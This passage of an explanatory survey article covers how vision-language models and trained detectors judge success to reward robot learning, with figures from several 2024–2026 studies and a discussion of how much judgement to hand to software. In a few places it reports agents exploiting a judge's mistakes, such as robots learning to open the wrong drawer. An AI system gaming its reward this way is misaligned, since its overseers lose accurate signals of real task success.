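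The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates photorealistic worlds as the agent moves through them. After training in urban scenes, the agent scored higher on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural scenes it hadn't practised in. Gemini scored these attempts too. Genie 3 generates images rather than keeping a list of objects and their positions, so scripted checks like those used in the research worlds weren't available.

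### From one sentence to a reward

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduces the teacher's contribution to a single sentence that describes the goal. Training follows the same loop as Christiano and colleagues' method, but a vision-language model replaces the person and compares single images instead of clips. The program draws two images at random from the agent's practice and prompts the model to describe how well each one achieves the goal. It then includes this analysis in a second prompt, to which the model replies 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no discernible difference. The program discards the pairs marked −1. Each time it updates the reward model, it also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience.

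Only the sentence about the goal changes in the prompts from task to task. Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling any. It worked substantially better than asking the model for a score between 0 and 1. It also beat methods that use models trained on captioned pictures to calculate the reward from how closely an image matches the text.

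Discarding pairs keeps guesses out of the data, but it can also remove comparisons the reward model needs near the end of a task. Suppose the task is "put the cup on the table", and one image shows the cup resting there while another shows the gripper holding it a centimetre above. If the vision-language model detects no difference, the program discards the pair, and the reward model may never learn that the robot should let go. Dong, Xia and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, that such methods help when the model reliably distinguishes the states that matter, but work poorly when those states look alike.

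The method also assumes that success is visible in a single image. An image of a cup on the table looks the same whether the robot set the cup down gently or dropped it on the way, so adding "gently" to the sentence would change little.

The teacher's choice of words can affect the reward in ways the teacher doesn't expect. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes rewards based on image-text similarity as noisy and says their accuracy depends heavily on how the task is worded. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists other weaknesses of general-purpose models as judges. These models locate objects imprecisely, their scores change with the camera angle and lighting, and they are poor at recognising failed attempts. The last weakness is especially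 harmful because a robot that is still learning mostly fails.

### Showing the judge what success looks like

A teacher can supply examples of success instead of describing it. *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a software judge on such examples and used it to improve a robot policy that had learned from five demonstrations per task. The policy practised inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement.

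The judge was a vision-language model with fixed weights and a small trainable network on top. Each frame in the training data was labelled 1 if the robot had completed the task by then and 0 if it hadn't. Some attempts came from experts and others from the robot's own policy, so the judge could learn what this robot's attempts looked like.

During practice, the judge estimates the probability of success at each step. Once the estimate exceeds 0.5, the imagined attempt ends and that probability becomes its reward. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts that began at the same starting point. If four attempts earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and the last has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

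All four attempts count as successes, so here the policy learns only from differences in the judge's confidence. Xiao and colleagues chose to use confidence because a plain yes or no gives the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt succeeds. But higher confidence might reflect a clearer view of the object rather than a better placement.

They compared the result with a method that practised in an ordinary simulator and used the simulator's own success check. The figures are success rates on four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks:

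| Task group | Before practice | Trained judge, imagined attempts | Simulator's check, simulated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 84.0% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Object | 74.2% | 86.6% | 83.4% |
| Spatial | 84.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Long | 57.0% | 57.8% | 58.4% |

The trained judge did about as well as the simulator's check, though neither helped much on the long tasks. Xiao and colleagues also tried prompting a pretrained vision-language model to judge whether the task was complete. Dong and colleagues report that the prompted judge helped little and could impair learning on the harder tasks, but that training on labelled attempts made the feedback useful.

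This is good evidence for using examples rather than instructions alone, but the labels probably took little human effort because LIBERO already has a scripted success test for each task. In a kitchen without such a test, someone would have to watch the robot's attempts and mark when each succeeded.

*RoboReward* reported a similar result in a broader comparison of 22 models, using recordings of physical robots with labels that people had verified. An 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge robots was more accurate overall than much larger general-purpose models. Accuracy still varied considerably between robots and scenes.

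Zhai and colleagues avoided frame-by-frame human labels by calculating progress from time. Their judge takes two images from a recording and predicts how much of the remaining task the robot or person completed between them. If the recording has 100 frames and the images are frames 40 and 70, the correct label is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.5. This method assumes that every recording shows a successful and efficient performance, so a human must decide which recordings to include. If a demonstrator pauses, the formula counts the pause as progress, which is one reason the researchers set the label to zero when two images are almost identical.

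The software judge was trained on more than 4,000 hours of recordings, most of them of people rather than robots. On four tasks with physical robots, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Even with software judging the attempts, human help with exploration improved sample efficiency by about 50% and brought success rates up to 100%.

### An operator who keeps correcting the judge

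A success detector trained only once can become unreliable when the lighting or the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore kept an operator involved during training and used her confirmations to update the detector. They tested this on six tasks with two kinds of physical robot arm, not in a simulated world.

The robot receives a reward of 1 when the operator confirms success, or when the detector puts the probability of success above 0.95 for two frames in a row. But only the operator's confirmations become positive examples for training the detector. Every other frame becomes a provisional negative, even if the detector classified it as a success. If the detector mistakes a shadow for an inserted plug, the robot may get an undeserved reward, but the detector won't be trained to treat that frame as a success.

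The detector also changes slowly. A new version must reach a balanced accuracy of 92% on examples held back from its training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, so guessing scores 50%. If the new version passes, the program moves the working detector's parameters a tenth of the way towards the new version's.

In two of the tasks, pushing a piece of candy and stowing a medicine box, the researchers changed the scene twice during training. By the end, the updated detector matched the operator's confirmations about 96% of the time for the candy and 91% for the box. A detector that was never updated matched them 46% and 40% of the time, no better than guessing.

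The updates also seem to have helped the robot. Under altered lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of candy trials and 73% of box trials, compared with 70% and 47% for a version without the updating detector. Each figure comes from one selected policy, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues stress that agreement with confirmations isn't the same as recognising success, since an operator may confirm late or not at all. The probability that a frame gets a confirmation is

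P(confirmed) = q × P(success)

where q is the chance that the operator confirms a success when it occurs. Suppose frames from a tidy scene show success 90% of the time but she confirms only half of those successes, while frames from a cluttered scene show success 60% of the time and she confirms 90% of them. The detector then sees confirmations for 45% of the tidy frames and 54% of the cluttered ones. It will learn to favour the cluttered scene, although success is rarer there.

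An operator who comes to trust the detector can cause a related problem. If it detects a success before she reacts and she doesn't confirm it, that frame becomes a negative example. Like Cobot's users, she is silent because she is satisfied, but the program treats her silence as weak evidence of failure.

### How much judgement to hand over

The strongest argument for letting software judge success is that a person can't watch an agent practise in many games at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add that human operators tire, react at varying speeds and are expensive to employ. Yet in their system people still label each attempt as a success or failure, while software uses a single demonstration to steer a physical robot back on course when it strays or gets stuck.

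On five of the six tasks, training this way took no longer to reach perfect performance than a method with human corrections. Each of the two insertion tasks took only eight minutes of training. A person can easily judge every attempt for that long, so there was little reason to risk an unreliable software judge. Constant corrections demand far more attention, so automating them saved more work than automating the verdicts would have.

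Another argument for software is that it judges consistently, but this helps only if its verdicts are right. If five human raters are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong only about 6% of the time. Rerunning a verification program on a recording it misjudged repeats the mistake, and an agent can learn to rely on that mistake.

The harm from a judge's mistakes also depends on how training uses its verdicts. Dong and colleagues describe SOAR, a system in which a vision-language model chose tasks from a fixed list for five robots and picked out the successful attempts. Only 63% of the attempts it accepted were real successes, yet retraining the policy on them improved it. This can happen when a robot succeeds less often than that. If it succeeds in 30% of its attempts, for example, keeping only the accepted ones raises the share of successes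 in its training data to 63%. For a robot that already succeeds 80% of the time, selection with the same precision would lower that share to 63%.

The judge's errors do more harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge overrates, as the robots that opened the wrong drawer did. The mistakes can spread further if software also designs the training. In ENPIRE, another system in the survey, a coding agent wrote a reward program for physical two-armed robots from a few minutes of demonstrations, and people helped refine it. Agents then rewrote the training code and kept the ideas with the highest reported success. The system reached near-perfect success on dexterous tasks. But the reward program stayed fixed while the agents worked, so any error in it would have influenced the choice of training code as well as the robot's behaviour. The researchers also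 checked the program against a separate set of labelled examples, but only for one task.

The final evaluation is therefore a poor place to save human effort. Using a different model to score the results helps, but may not be enough. In the evaluation of ROOT, a method that writes reward code, a panel of vision-language models scored the results without seeing the method or the code. The panel still gave favourable ratings to a competing method whose robots had low gait accuracy, so the evaluation also used measurements from the simulator and, for some tasks, human preferences. The SIMA Team already had people rating videos from six other games. Asking them to rate a sample of the improved agent's attempts in ASKA would have shown whether the rise in Gemini's scores matched human ratings.
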